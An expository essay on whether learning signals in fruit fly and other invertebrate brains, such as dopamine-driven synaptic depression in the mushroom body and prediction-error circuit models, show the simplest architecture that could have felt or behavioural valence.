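# Learning signals in insect and other invertebrate brains as test cases for the simplest architecture that could have valence

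## Valence, prediction errors and why small brains matter

In psychology, valence is the positive or negative quality of a stimulus, state or experience. Sugar has positive valence for most animals, and an electric shock has negative valence. Animals are born with some valences and learn many more. Much of this learning depends on a few signalling chemicals, chiefly dopamine and, in insects, octopamine. Neurons release them when something good or bad happens, which changes the synapses (connections between neurons) that were active at about the same time. Afterwards the animal approaches cues that came with food and avoids cues that came with harm.

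Theories of learning from reward and punishment often centre on the prediction error, which is the reinforcement an animal receives minus the reinforcement it predicted, with reward counted as positive and punishment as negative. Some philosophers and scientists have proposed that pleasantness and unpleasantness are nothing more than positive and negative prediction errors. Fruit flies, bees, worms and other small invertebrates are useful for examining this proposal because they learn from reward and punishment with relatively few neurons, and biologists can follow some of that learning from cell to cell.

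### A fly, an odour and a shock

In *Classical conditioning and retention in normal and mutant Drosophila melanogaster* (1985), Tully and Quinn trained fruit flies to avoid an odour. They put about 150 flies in a tube lined with a copper grid and blew one odour through it for a minute while the grid delivered twelve 60-volt shocks. After half a minute of clean air, the flies got a minute of a second odour with no shock. They then had two minutes to choose between the arms of a T-shaped maze, with one odour coming from each. Tully and Quinn had adjusted the odours beforehand so that untrained flies split evenly between them.

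About 93% of the trained flies avoided the odour that had come with the shock, 4% avoided the other one, and the rest stayed in the middle. When the shock came just before the odour, the flies learned nothing. Shocks alone, odours alone, or the two well apart in time made flies slightly less inclined to avoid both odours equally, so a general upset from the shock does not explain the choice. The flies still avoided the shocked odour a day later. Laboratories use almost the same procedure today. *Light Exposure Ameliorates Tau-Induced Deficits via Adenosine Signaling and Mitochondrial Quality Control*, a 2026 study of flies used to model a brain disease, has the same twelve pulses, at 90 volts.

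The flies froze or jumped at each pulse, although they seemed to recover in the 3.75 seconds before the next one. Afterwards they behaved as though the odour signalled something bad. Whether the flies felt anything unpleasant is a separate question, and the word "valence" tends to obscure the difference.

### Behavioural valence and felt valence

Behavioural valence is the tendency of a stimulus or state to make an animal approach or avoid, whether or not the animal feels anything. Felt valence is the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a conscious experience. The T-maze measures only behavioural valence, and only for a group of flies, since each fly makes a single choice.

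Biologists who write about valence in flies usually mean behavioural valence. *Learning with reinforcement prediction errors* (Bennett, Philippides and Nowotny, 2021) presents a computer model of the mushroom body, the paired structure in the insect brain where smells and other cues become linked to reward and punishment. Some of its output neurons push the fly towards approach and others towards avoidance, and Bennett and colleagues tie behavioural valence to the difference between the two groups' firing rates. Neither this definition nor the rest of their work depends on whether flies have experiences.

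In *Conditioning of leg position in normal and mutant Drosophila*, Booker and Quinn (1981) trained flies to lift a leg to avoid a shock, and more than 90% of headless flies met their criterion for having learned. Anyone who takes learned avoidance as proof of suffering has to accept that headless flies suffer or explain what the head contributes to suffering.

A theory that equates valence with prediction error is about felt valence, but the evidence for it in small animals is about behavioural valence. The argument is roughly that the animal learns to avoid something, and a signed prediction error explains the learning, so the animal's brain contains such an error. Since the error is the unpleasantness, the animal has unpleasant experiences. Experiments can test the early steps, but further tests of avoidance cannot establish that the error is the unpleasantness, because a fly would avoid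 an odour in the same way if the error drove its learning and it felt nothing.

A defender of the theory can fairly reply that we don't establish identities of this kind from behaviour alone. People accepted that heat is molecular motion because the identification explained so much. But then the case for the theory has to come mainly from creatures that can tell us what they feel, and it extends to flies only if whatever makes the identity true in people is also present in flies. The stronger version of the theory holds that any signed error that drives learning is felt, while the weaker version holds that an error makes experience pleasant or unpleasant in animals that are already conscious. On the weaker version, finding an error in a fly does little to settle whether the fly has felt valence.

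### The delta rule

The simplest account of learning from prediction errors is the delta rule. Write V for the reinforcement that an animal predicts from a cue, r for the reinforcement it then receives, and a for a learning rate between 0 and 1. After each trial:

V becomes V + a(r − V)

The term in brackets is the prediction error. Suppose each shock counts as −1, a is 0.5, and a fly is meeting an odour for the first time, so V is 0.

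| Trial | Prediction before | Reinforcement | Prediction error | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| 3 | −0.75 | −1 | −0.25 | −0.875 |

The shock stays the same, but the error halves from one trial to the next. If the odour then comes without a shock on the fourth trial, r is 0 and the error is +0.875, so the prediction moves back to about −0.44. The error is positive although nothing good has happened to the fly.

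These numbers raise some doubt about the idea that felt valence is the prediction error. Taken literally, the idea implies that the third shock feels a quarter as unpleasant as the first, and that the missing fourth shock feels almost as pleasant as the first was unpleasant. The claim about the fourth trial is fairly believable, because people feel relief when an expected pain doesn't come. The claim about the third is harder to accept for anyone who has had a painful injection they fully expected, though a defender could say that the pain causes other errors that the forecast did not cancel.

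A learner could instead use a raw reinforcement signal, which reflects the full strength of the shock however well the animal predicted it. If each trial changes V to V + ar, the predictions over the first three trials are −0.5, −1 and −1.5, and they keep growing in magnitude until something else stops them. According to Bennett and colleagues, the practical advantage of prediction errors is that they shrink as the prediction improves, which makes learning more stable.

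Learning in flies levels off with repeated training. Tully and Quinn scored learning as the share of flies that avoided the shocked odour minus the share that avoided the other, so 0 means no learning and 1 means perfect learning. The score was 0.89 after one round of training, 0.90 after two, 0.88 after three and 0.90 after five. The delta rule would produce this plateau, but so would a synapse that cannot change any further, or a test in which nearly every fly already chooses correctly. The delta rule as written also predicts that avoidance should fade if the odour keeps arriving without a shock, whereas Tully and Quinn found avoidance very resistant to this treatment. A smaller learning rate for positive errors than for negative ones would fix the mismatch, but it would be an extra assumption.

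*Reinforcement Learning as a Robotics-Inspired Framework for Insect Navigation* (Lochner, Honerkamp and colleagues, 2024) describes the temporal-difference form of the error, which applies to events that unfold over several steps. The error is r + γV(next state) − V(present state), where γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later reinforcement. Each prediction can therefore be updated using the one that follows it.

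### Three factors at a synapse

A brain has to store V somewhere, and the usual candidate is the strength of its synapses. Many models of learning from reward use a three-factor rule for changing that strength:

weight change = rate × presynaptic activity × postsynaptic activity × modulator

The weight is the strength of one synapse. Presynaptic activity is the firing of the neuron that sends the signal, and postsynaptic activity is the firing of the neuron that receives it. The modulator is a third signal, such as dopamine, that arrives from elsewhere. Because the rule multiplies its terms, the weight stays the same if any of them is zero. This would explain why the fly still treated the second odour as harmless. The neurons that respond to that odour were quiet during the shocks, and no punishment signal arrived when they fired.

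In a three-factor learning rule, the modulator can carry either a prediction error or a raw reinforcement signal, and the rule calculates the change in synaptic strength the same way in both cases. An animal can therefore learn by this rule without computing prediction errors, so such learning is not enough to show that it has valence under theories that identify valence with prediction error.

The modulator can also be broadcast, which reduces the wiring needed. One neuron with many branches releases the same chemical over thousands of synapses, and each synapse's own recent activity determines whether it changes. A small brain could not support the wiring needed to send every synapse a separate signal. The adult fly's brain has roughly 390 synapses for each neuron, on the counts given below, so it cannot have a separate teaching neuron for every synapse.

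In a simple enough circuit, the broadcast loses no accuracy. Suppose the prediction V is the sum of each input's activity x times its weight w, and the mistake is measured as ½(r − V)², which is essentially the measure that Bennett and colleagues use. The slope of this measure with respect to any one weight is −(r − V)x, so the mistake shrinks fastest if each weight changes by the learning rate times x times (r − V). The learning rate is a constant, x is available at the synapse, and (r − V) is a single number that all the synapses share. If ten input cells respond to an odour, each with activity 1, and the learning rate is 0.05, the prediction moves by 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 of the error, which matches the table above.

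This version has no postsynaptic term, and Bennett and colleagues also leave it out for the fly, in line with experiments on fly synapses. The term becomes useful when different output neurons stand for different actions, because it confines the change to the action the animal took. Lochner and colleagues include it for that reason in their sketch of how an insect might learn routes. A weakness of the broadcast is that it changes every active synapse, including those that had nothing to do with the outcome. In a network with several layers of learning synapses, one shared signal also cannot specify how much each synapse contributed to the error.

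### How small the brains are

Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, traced every neuron they could find in electron microscope images of one female fly's brain and counted 139,255 neurons with 54.5 million synapses between them. Raji and Potter (2021), in *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains*, had earlier stained the nuclei of the neurons in fly brains, broken the brains up into a suspension of nuclei, and counted a sample under a microscope. Their estimate was 43% higher than the traced count. Godfrey, Swartzlander and Gronenberg (2021), in *Allometric analysis of brain cell number in Hymenoptera*, used the same suspension method on honeybees and got a count well below the older figures from brain sections, one of which appears in *Arthropod spatial cognition*.

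| Animal | Count | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 neurons, often rounded to 300 | Dorkenwald and colleagues give the rounded figure |
| Newly hatched fly larva | about 3,000 neurons | Dorkenwald and colleagues |
| Adult fruit fly | 139,255 neurons | Dorkenwald and colleagues |
| Adult fruit fly | 199,380 ± 3,400 neurons | Raji and Potter |
| Honeybee | about 613,000 brain cells (standard deviation 128,000) | Godfrey and colleagues |
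| Honeybee worker | about 810,000 neurons | *Arthropod spatial cognition* |

Only the worm's neuron count is exact. The suspension method gives the higher figure for the fly and the lower one for the bee, so it does not seem to consistently overcount or undercount. It is also noisy on tissue this small. Raji and Potter's counts varied by about 25% when they prepared brains singly and by about 8% when they pooled three at a time. The newer honeybee figure includes cells that are not neurons. In the fly, neurons make up about 92% of the brain's cells, and if the bee is similar, it has about 560,000 neurons.

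### Necessary, sufficient and minimal

An architecture is a set of parts and the way they connect. For the fly and its odour, the parts might be input cells that respond to smells, an output that biases movement, and a modulator that changes the synapses between them. Discussions of the simplest architecture that could have valence often move between three properties without distinguishing them.

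A part is necessary for a capacity if nothing that lacks the part has the capacity. Experiments seldom show this. They usually show that removing a part from one species impairs its performance on one task. Booker and Quinn's headless flies show why the difference matters. They had no mushroom bodies, which are in the head, but they still learned to avoid a shock, though they could hardly have learned about a smell.

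An architecture is sufficient for a capacity if everything that has the architecture has the capacity. Engineers can test whether an architecture is sufficient for behavioural valence by building it and watching whether it learns to approach and avoid. There is no agreed test for felt valence that works on a fly, so the insect evidence supports only conditional claims, that a certain set of parts is enough if a certain theory is true. A spreadsheet can store a prediction, compute a signed error and update itself, as in the three trials above, so someone who thinks that a signed error which drives learning is sufficient for felt valence has to accept that the spreadsheet has felt valence. Most people will want to add a condition, perhaps that the system is conscious or has a body to protect, and that condition then becomes part of the sufficient architecture.

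An architecture is minimal for a capacity if it is sufficient and removing any part would make it insufficient. Two different architectures can both be minimal for the same capacity, so a part of a minimal architecture may still be unnecessary in general. A minimal architecture also need not have the fewest neurons. *Arthropod spatial cognition* mentions a wasp with only 215 brain neurons that have a nucleus, and tiny insects of this kind still fly, mate and search for hosts. The delta rule for a single odour needs only about a dozen cells: ten inputs, one output, and one teaching neuron that receives both the shock and the output's prediction. The fly's 139,255 neurons are an upper limit on the number needed for odour learning, and the actual number is probably much lower, since most of the fly's neurons have other functions.

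## How dopamine changes a synapse in the fly mushroom body

Tully and Quinn's flies learned within a minute to avoid an odour paired with shocks. Biologists can now follow much of what happens in the brain during that minute, from the odour's arrival to the weakening of particular synapses.

### From the odour to the Kenyon cells

Flies smell with receptor neurons, most of which carry only one type of odour receptor. Neurons with the same receptor send their signals to the same glomerulus, a small cluster of synapses. The fly has 51 glomeruli, according to the review *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body*. Projection neurons then carry the signals to the Kenyon cells of the mushroom body and to the lateral horn, a separate region that helps encode how strong an odour is and whether it is good or bad.

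Only about 5% of the Kenyon cells respond reliably to any one odour, according to Yamada, Davidson and Hige (2024), *Cyclic nucleotide-induced bidirectional long-term synaptic plasticity in Drosophila mushroom body*. That is about 100 cells out of 2,000. The wiring between projection neurons and Kenyon cells varies from fly to fly, so the same odour activates different Kenyon cells in different flies. Individual Kenyon cells therefore can't have a fixed, innate good or bad meaning, and any meaning must come from what happens at their outputs.

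Kenyon cell axons run side by side in bundles called lobes. Dopamine neurons and output neurons meet the lobes at particular places, which divides them into compartments. *Mushroom body output neurons encode valence and guide memory-based action selection* (Aso, Sitaraman and colleagues, 2014) gives the numbers for one side of the brain.

| Part | Number on each side |
|---|---|
| Kenyon cells | about 2,000 |
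| Compartments in the lobes | 15 |
| Output neurons | 34, of 21 types |
| Output neurons that collect from the compartment γ1pedc | 1 |
| PPL1 dopamine neurons that supply γ1pedc | 1 or 2 |

Electric shock activates dopamine neurons in the PPL1 cluster, and sugar activates dopamine neurons in the PAM cluster. If experimenters activate certain of these neurons while a fly smells an odour, even without shock or sugar, the fly later avoids or approaches that odour, depending on which neurons they activated.

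### What the output neurons do

Aso and colleagues used light to test how each type of output neuron affects behaviour. They bred flies in which chosen output neurons contained a protein that makes neurons fire under red light, then put about 20 females at a time in a dark, round arena 10 cm across. After 30 seconds they lit two of the four quadrants in red for 30 seconds, and after another 30 seconds of darkness they lit the other two. The flies had no training and smelled no odour. The score was the number of flies in the lit quadrants minus the number in the dark ones, divided by the total. They ran 11 to 29 tests on each genetic line and 67 on control flies.

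Flies from some lines gathered in the light, and flies from others avoided it. All the types of output neuron that repelled flies release glutamate, and all the types that attracted them release either GABA or acetylcholine. Single types often had weak effects, and some of the strongest effects came from lines in which the light activated three or five types together. When Aso and colleagues combined two lines with similar effects in the same fly, the preference generally became stronger, and when they combined two with opposite effects, the result fell in between. This fits the assumption in Bennett and colleagues' model that behaviour depends on the difference in activity between the approach neurons and the avoidance neurons.

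Aso and colleagues also tracked single flies as they reached the border between light and dark. The share of flies that left the border zone on the lit side correlated closely with the preference score (r = 0.91), but the change in walking speed did not (r = 0.13). Flies turned back at different moments and in different directions, and they walked normally inside the lit area. When the light activated bitter-taste neurons instead, flies sped up as they entered the lit area. Aso and colleagues concluded that output neurons bias a fly's choice of direction without dictating particular movements, which is why they say the neurons encode valence.

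The arena measured behavioural valence, and the review *What could evolve in the evolution of memory?* points out that even for this the labels "approach neuron" and "avoidance neuron" are simplifications. In Aso and colleagues' sleep experiments, much the same neurons that repelled flies also kept them awake, and those that attracted flies made them sleep more.

Aso and colleagues also tested which output neurons a fly needs for learned avoidance. They trained flies with odour and shock, blocked one set of output neurons throughout, and tested memory two hours later. Only one of 23 genetic lines showed a clear memory loss with the milder of their two blocking methods. In that line, they had blocked the single output neuron of the γ1pedc compartment, which releases GABA and attracts flies when active. These flies still avoided shocks and responded normally to the odours, so the block had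 impaired their memory rather than their senses. The same neuron was also necessary when the cue was a colour. The screen may have missed other necessary neurons, since Aso and colleagues set their criteria to avoid false positives.

### Dopamine weakens the active synapses

Hige, Aso and colleagues (2015), in *Heterosynaptic Plasticity Underlies Aversive Olfactory Learning in Drosophila*, measured how dopamine affects the synapses between Kenyon cells and output neurons. They paired an odour with light that made particular dopamine neurons fire. The pairing made flies learn and weakened the output neuron's response to that odour. The average drop was "around 80 percent", according to Glenn Turner, one of the researchers, in Medical Xpress (2015).

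Light may drive dopamine neurons harder than a shock does, so ordinary learning may not produce a drop this large. But ordinary training also weakens the same synapses. In *Visualization of learning-induced synaptic plasticity in output neurons*, a single pairing of an odour with a shock reduced the odour's input to the γ1pedc output neuron and made flies avoid the odour.

The depression is specific to the odour because only the synapses of active Kenyon cells weaken. If two odours each activate a random 100 of the 2,000 cells, they share about five, so weakening the synapses of the cells that respond to one odour affects only about 5% of the cells that respond to the other. Odours that activate more similar sets of cells share more of the weakening, and Hige and colleagues found that this overlap determined how far a memory for one odour carried over to another.

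Yamada and colleagues worked out more of the mechanism in brains removed from flies. They made a small group of Kenyon cells fire twice a second for a minute while puffing dopamine onto the γ1pedc compartment. After this pairing, the Kenyon cells produced smaller currents in the output neuron. To find out which side of the synapse had changed, the researchers also stimulated the Kenyon cells with two pulses 400 milliseconds apart. A synapse that releases less transmitter at the first pulse usually has more left for the second, so the second response grows relative to the first. This happened after the pairing, so at least part of the change was in the Kenyon cells.

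Dopamine raises the level of cyclic AMP, a small signalling molecule, inside the Kenyon cell. In most animals cyclic AMP strengthens synapses, but Yamada and colleagues found that it weakens these ones. In the standard account, an enzyme that makes cyclic AMP responds to the coincidence of dopamine and Kenyon cell activity, so the two together should produce much more cyclic AMP than dopamine alone. Yamada and colleagues found no sign of this extra cyclic AMP. When they raised cyclic AMP with a drug, the synapses did not show the same depression unless the Kenyon cells were also firing. The synapses still need both signals to weaken this way, but the signals seem to combine at a later step than biologists had thought.

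The change also varies among boutons, the swellings where a Kenyon cell's axon releases transmitter. *Dopamine-Dependent Plasticity Is Heterogeneously Expressed by Presynaptic Calcium Activity across Individual Boutons* reports that after pairing with dopamine, the calcium signal rose at some boutons and fell at others, even on what was probably the same axon. The direction depended on the signal's initial strength. The total input to the output neuron, summed over many boutons, still becomes weaker.

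### Why punishment works by weakening approach

Punishment teaches a fly to avoid an odour mainly by weakening the connection between the odour and approach, rather than by strengthening the connection between the odour and avoidance. Dopamine that follows an odour weakens synapses, and the PPL1 neurons that respond to shock release it mostly in compartments whose output neurons promote approach. The PAM neurons that respond to sugar release dopamine mostly in compartments whose output neurons promote avoidance, so sugar mainly weakens the connection between the odour and avoidance.

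Suppose a new odour drives the approach neurons and the avoidance neurons with a total strength of 10 each. The two cancel, so the mushroom body pushes the fly neither towards the odour nor away from it. If half of the approach drive comes through one compartment, and a shock weakens the odour's synapses there by 80%, that compartment's contribution falls from 5 to 1. Approach drive is now 6 and avoidance drive is still 10, so the fly turns away even though no synapse onto an avoidance neuron has changed.

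Aso and colleagues proposed this kind of balance to explain how dopamine in a single compartment can have such a strong effect, even though an odour activates output neurons in every compartment. As evidence, they cite earlier experiments in which disrupting the Kenyon cells had surprisingly little effect on flies' untrained preferences between odours. We would expect this if the output neurons' effects on behaviour cancel out before learning, while other circuits, such as the lateral horn, supply the inborn preferences.

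The γ1pedc neuron probably adds a second effect, because it inhibits other output neurons. Perisse, Owald and colleagues (2016) found in *Aversive Learning and Appetitive Motivation Toggle Feed-Forward Inhibition* that training with punishment lastingly weakens the odour's drive to this neuron, and that stimulating the neuron mainly inhibits output neurons that direct avoidance. With less inhibition after training, the avoidance neurons should respond more strongly to the odour. In the example above, avoidance might rise from 10 to 12 while approach falls to 6.

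If this explanation is right, flies should need their avoidance neurons to express a memory of punishment. Aso and colleagues did not find this when they blocked subsets of the avoidance neurons that release glutamate. They suggested that the remaining neurons might have compensated and that a proper test would require blocking more of them at once. Until someone does that, the evidence for the loss of approach is stronger than the evidence for the gain in avoidance.

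Memories of reward depend on more cells than memories of shock do. Eight of the 23 lines showed a loss of memory for an odour paired with sugar, while only one showed a loss for an odour paired with shock. In six of the eight lines, Aso and colleagues had blocked neurons that release acetylcholine, as many approach neurons do. In the other two, they had blocked neurons that release glutamate, as the avoidance neurons do. Their model allows for both results because it assumes that reward weakens the odour's drive to the avoidance neurons, which then inhibit the approach neurons less.

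The direction of a synaptic change is not enough to tell whether a fly has learned something good or bad. The same weakening makes an odour attractive in one compartment and repulsive in another, because what the fly learns from the dopamine depends on which output neuron is on the other side of the synapse. A researcher who wants to find behavioural valence in a wiring diagram therefore has to follow the connections as far as the fly's movements.

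Weakening also has a limit, since a synapse that has lost 80% of its strength can lose only the remaining 20%. This limit could account for the plateau in Tully and Quinn's scores.

### The order of odour and dopamine

The depression that Hige and colleagues found depended strictly on the order of odour and dopamine. The order matters because an animal gains little from learning that an odour follows a shock. In *Distinct Dopamine Receptor Pathways Underlie the Temporal Sensitivity of Associative Learning* (2019), Handler, Graham and colleagues varied the timing of an odour and dopamine reinforcement while simultaneously recording flies' neural activity and behaviour. The odour's synapses weakened when the odour came first and strengthened when the dopamine came first. By changing the order, Handler and colleagues could create an association on one trial and reverse it on the next.

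Two dopamine receptors, DopR1 and DopR2, contribute to this difference. Handler and colleagues found that the receptors act through different signalling molecules inside the cell, and that one pathway weakens the synapse while the other strengthens it. The evidence that these synaptic changes cause the changes in behaviour is partly correlational, since the flies' attraction to the odour reversed along with the changes in the synapses.

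A simple way to write the rule is:

weight change = rate × Kenyon cell activity × (dopamine before − dopamine after)

"Before" and "after" mean that dopamine arrives shortly before or shortly after the odour. For an odour with activity 1, a learning rate of 0.5 and one unit of dopamine, the weight falls by 0.5 if the dopamine comes after the odour and rises by 0.5 if it comes before. In a real synapse the effect presumably fades as the gap grows. The synapse therefore has to keep some trace of recent activity, which a rule that multiplied only simultaneous activity and dopamine would leave out.

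Tully and Quinn's flies learned nothing when the shock came just before the odour, but Handler and colleagues' results suggest they should have come to like the odour a little. The results could differ because a shock activates several kinds of dopamine neuron as well as pain and movement circuits, or because the interval between shock and odour was too long or too short for the synapses to strengthen.

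Nitric oxide, as well as timing, can strengthen a synapse. Some dopamine neurons release it along with dopamine, and it raises the level of cyclic GMP, a relative of cyclic AMP. When Yamada and colleagues activated the cyclic GMP pathway with a drug while the Kenyon cells fired, the synapses slowly strengthened. One neuron can thus release both dopamine and nitric oxide, which have opposite effects on the same synapse, with nitric oxide acting more slowly.

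### Does the fly use a three-factor rule?

Under a three-factor rule, the synapse between a Kenyon cell and an output neuron would change only if both cells fired and dopamine was present. The γ1pedc synapse does not seem to need the output neuron to fire. Yamada and colleagues blocked the output neuron's spikes with a drug inside the cell and held its voltage at −60 millivolts throughout, but dopamine and Kenyon cell activity together still weakened the synapses. Hige and colleagues call this plasticity heterosynaptic, meaning that it depends on a third neuron instead of on firing in the receiving cell.

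On this evidence, the fly's rule for learning about punishment has two factors, Kenyon cell activity and dopamine. The recordings rule out a need for spikes in the output neuron, but they don't show that nothing else in that neuron matters. An electrode near the cell body may not fully control the voltage in distant branches, and the Kenyon cells' transmitter still reached its receptors.

Other synapses in the mushroom body may work differently. *Postsynaptic plasticity of cholinergic synapses* describes an experiment on M6, an output neuron that promotes avoidance. The experimenters replaced the Kenyon cells' input with puffs of acetylcholine, the transmitter those cells release, while using light to activate dopamine neurons. Afterwards M6 responded more strongly to acetylcholine, and the effect outlasted the training. Activity in the output neuron together with dopamine was enough to cause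 this change, without the Kenyon cells firing. The experimenters also found that flies need changes on the receiving side of the synapse to remember rewards.

The M6 experiment therefore supports a role for the postsynaptic cell, but it doesn't show that the synapse needs all three factors at once, because two were again enough, although a different two. The direction of the change is also puzzling, because a stronger response in a neuron that promotes avoidance should make an odour less attractive, and earlier studies of sugar training had found a relative weakening in M4, a closely related neuron. The artificial pairing may have activated a mixture of dopamine neurons that sugar would not activate in a living fly.

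*A mechanistic model of dopamine modulated learning in the olfactory system* (Menzat and Vogels, 2017) also proposes a true three-factor rule for this circuit. Each synapse changes according to the relative timing of spikes in the Kenyon cell and the output neuron, and dopamine sets the rate of change. The rule is based on experimental reports that spike timing matters at these synapses. Such a model can show that a rule would work, but recordings like Yamada and colleagues' are needed to find out whether flies use it.

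The "postsynaptic" activity in *Coincident postsynaptic activity gates presynaptic dopamine release to induce plasticity* is activity in Kenyon cells, which are postsynaptic to the dopamine neurons. The paper's experiments suggest that dopamine neurons release dopamine only onto Kenyon cells that are receiving two kinds of input at the same time. If so, Kenyon cell activity and dopamine are not independent factors, because the activity partly controls whether dopamine reaches the cell.

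These findings matter for claims about the simplest architecture that could have valence. If a theory required a three-factor rule for valence, it would exclude the γ1pedc compartment, although the compartment supports quick and strong learning about punishment. The compartment would qualify if the theory required only a reinforcement signal that changes behaviour, and its output neuron would not have to fire during learning.

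The postsynaptic term matters most when several outputs share the same modulator. The fly can do without this term, at least for odours, partly because different dopamine neurons modulate the synapses onto different output neurons. Its learning rule is simpler but its wiring is more elaborate, so the number of terms in a rule is a poor measure of how simple an architecture is.

### Many compartments and many signals

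Hige and colleagues found that dopamine in the mushroom body acts within the compartment where it is released and that its effects differ between compartments. A PPL1 neuron that supplies γ1pedc can reach the synapses of many Kenyon cells there without changing the synapses those cells make further along their axons. The fly's arrangement therefore lies between one teaching signal for the whole brain and one for each synapse.

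Aso and colleagues describe each compartment as a separate valuation unit that receives a reward or punishment signal and turns the pattern of Kenyon cell activity into a bias for or against approach. The γ1pedc unit has a single output neuron and one or two PPL1 neurons on each side of the brain. It is close to the dozen-cell learner for a single odour, but has many more inputs. Aso and colleagues showed that activating these PPL1 neurons with heat could replace the shock in training, and that blocking them impaired memory.

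The units also differ in how they learn. *Three Dopamine Pathways Induce Aversive Odor Memories with Different Stability* describes flies whose dopamine neurons fire when the temperature rises. One genetic line formed a significant memory of an odour at 27°C, while two others needed 28°C and 30°C. In all three, the memory grew with temperature, which suggests that the amount of dopamine represents the strength of the punishment. The memories also lasted for different times, depending on which neurons had produced them. A fly can therefore store the same event in several places, some of which change quickly and some of which retain the memory for longer.

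These stores can hold opposite memories of the same odour. Aso and colleagues gave flies an odour together with a mildly intoxicating dose of ethanol vapour. Half an hour later the flies avoided the odour, and a day later they preferred it. When the researchers silenced a single output neuron on each side of the brain, the one that collects from the compartment α′2, the flies still avoided the odour after a day, so the unpleasant memory had not simply faded in normal flies. Aso and colleagues suggest that flies form both memories at the same time and that separate circuits express them at different times.

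A theory that identifies valence with a teaching signal has to specify which of the fly's dopamine signals count. If they all do, a fly that smells an odour with ethanol has positive and negative valence at once, in different compartments. If only the total counts, the signals must come together somewhere, and the dopamine neurons that supply separate compartments are not an obvious place for this. The output neurons' effects add up in behaviour, but a theory based on that sum would be about what drives choice, not what drives learning. This problem arises whether or not fly dopamine carries a prediction error, because if it does, there are many errors.

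### What the larva keeps

The larva of the fruit fly also has a mushroom body, with far fewer cells. Thane, Viswanathan and colleagues (2019), in *Modulations of microbehaviour by associative memory strength in Drosophila larvae*, put the larva's whole nervous system at about 10,000 neurons. They trained groups of about 15 larvae by alternating dishes that contained a pear-like odour and the sugar fructose with dishes that contained neither. Other groups got the odour and the sugar in separate dishes. Each group then had three minutes to move towards or away from the odour. They measured learning as half the difference in odour preference between the two kinds of group, so a general liking for the odour could not produce a positive score.

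Larvae learned more when the fructose was more concentrated (0.2, 0.6 or 2 moles per litre) and when the odour was stronger. A rule that multiplies the activity of the input cells by the strength of the reinforcement signal would produce both results. One round of training was enough to produce a memory. A second and third round did not strengthen it by a statistically significant amount, although earlier studies had found a clearer increase.

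As in the adult, learning biased the larva's movements without producing a fixed response. A crawling larva alternates fairly straight runs with sideways sweeps of its head. After training with sugar, larvae made more sweeps when heading away from the odour than towards it, and their sweeps turned them more towards it. Their running speed hardly changed. Thane and colleagues found that the frequency and direction of the sweeps changed together in every experiment, which fits a single output that controls both. These behavioural measurements show that the larva keeps a graded, learned bias for or against an odour, but not whether it stores that bias by weakening the opposite tendency, as the adult does.

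## Does the fly's dopamine signal a prediction error?

Dopamine could weaken the synapses of the mushroom body whether it carried a raw reinforcement signal or a prediction error. With a raw signal, a shock releases as much dopamine on the tenth trial as on the first, whereas with a prediction error, the release shrinks as the fly learns and drops below its resting level when an expected shock does not come.

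The fly is an example of valence as error theories describe it only if its dopamine signals a prediction error. If the dopamine signals raw reward or punishment, regardless of what the fly expected, the fly still has behavioural valence, but its teaching neurons don't compute the error that those theories identify with pleasantness and unpleasantness. A different theory could identify pleasantness and unpleasantness with the raw signal, but it would imply that a fully expected shock is as unpleasant as a surprising one.

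Recordings from monkeys set the standard for comparison. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* describes experiments from the 1990s in which 55 to 80% of the recorded dopamine neurons behaved much as an error signal should. They fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted a reward, fired less when an expected reward failed to come, and did not respond to a reward that the monkey fully expected.

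### How a small circuit can compute an error

Bennett and colleagues proposed how the fly's mushroom body could do the same. Their model reduces it to two output neurons and two dopamine neurons. The approach output fires at rate m+ and the avoidance output at rate m−, and the fly's prediction for an odour is m = m+ − m−. As in the fly, reward dopamine weakens the odour's synapses onto the avoidance output, and punishment dopamine weakens its synapses onto the approach output.

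The model also has feedback from the output neurons to the dopamine neurons of opposite sign. The avoidance output excites the reward dopamine neuron, and the approach output excites the punishment dopamine neuron. If r+ is the reward, r− is the punishment, and Kenyon cells have no direct effect on the dopamine neurons, the dopamine neurons fire at these rates:

d+ = r+ + m−

d− = r− + m+

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

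d+ − d− = (r+ − r−) − (m+ − m−) = r − m

which is the prediction error. It may seem odd that a neuron that promotes avoidance should excite a neuron that responds to reward. The arrangement works because learning about a reward weakens the avoidance output, which then excites the reward dopamine neuron less. The same reward therefore releases less dopamine the next time.

In the simplest version that stays stable, each output changes after a trial by 0.5(3 − d), where d is the firing of the dopamine neuron that acts on its synapses. The 3 represents a constant tendency of active synapses to strengthen, so they weaken only when d is above 3. Suppose both outputs start at 3 and a reward of 2 comes with the odour on every trial. The approach output and the punishment dopamine neuron stay at 3, and the other values change as follows.

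| Trial | Avoidance output | Prediction | Reward dopamine | Error | Avoidance output afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 3.25 | 0.25 | 1.125 |

The error halves on every trial, as under the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.5. If the reward then stops, the reward dopamine neuron fires at 1.125, below its baseline of 3, and the avoidance output rises back to about 2.06.

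With a raw signal, the reward dopamine neuron would get no feedback and would fire at 5, its baseline plus the reward, on every trial. The avoidance output would lose 1 each time and reach zero after three trials. A reward of 1 would also bring it to zero, but after six trials, so a well-trained fly could no longer tell the two rewards apart. The memory would also survive any number of unrewarded trials, because dopamine at its baseline leaves the synapses unchanged.

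Bennett and colleagues assumed the constant strengthening to make the model work. In their first version, dopamine could only weaken synapses. The feedback itself then kept the dopamine neurons firing, and both outputs fell to zero for every odour, so the predictions all became equal and the simulated fly chose at random.

In this simple model, the prediction error is the difference between the firing of two dopamine neurons, and no cell or synapse receives both signals. Each synapse changes according to how far one of these neurons' firing departs from baseline. Someone who ties valence to prediction error therefore has to choose between that departure, which is physically present at the synapse, and the overall error, which only an observer of both neurons could calculate.

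### A ceiling on what the fly can learn

Synapses can't have negative strength, so the avoidance output can't fall below zero, and the prediction in the example can't rise above 3. Suppose the reward is 5. The avoidance output falls from 3 to 0.5 after one trial and to 0 after the next. With further training, the reward dopamine neuron keeps firing at 5 and the error stays at 2. A reward of 4 would also leave the fly with a prediction of 3, so the fly could not learn to prefer the larger reward.

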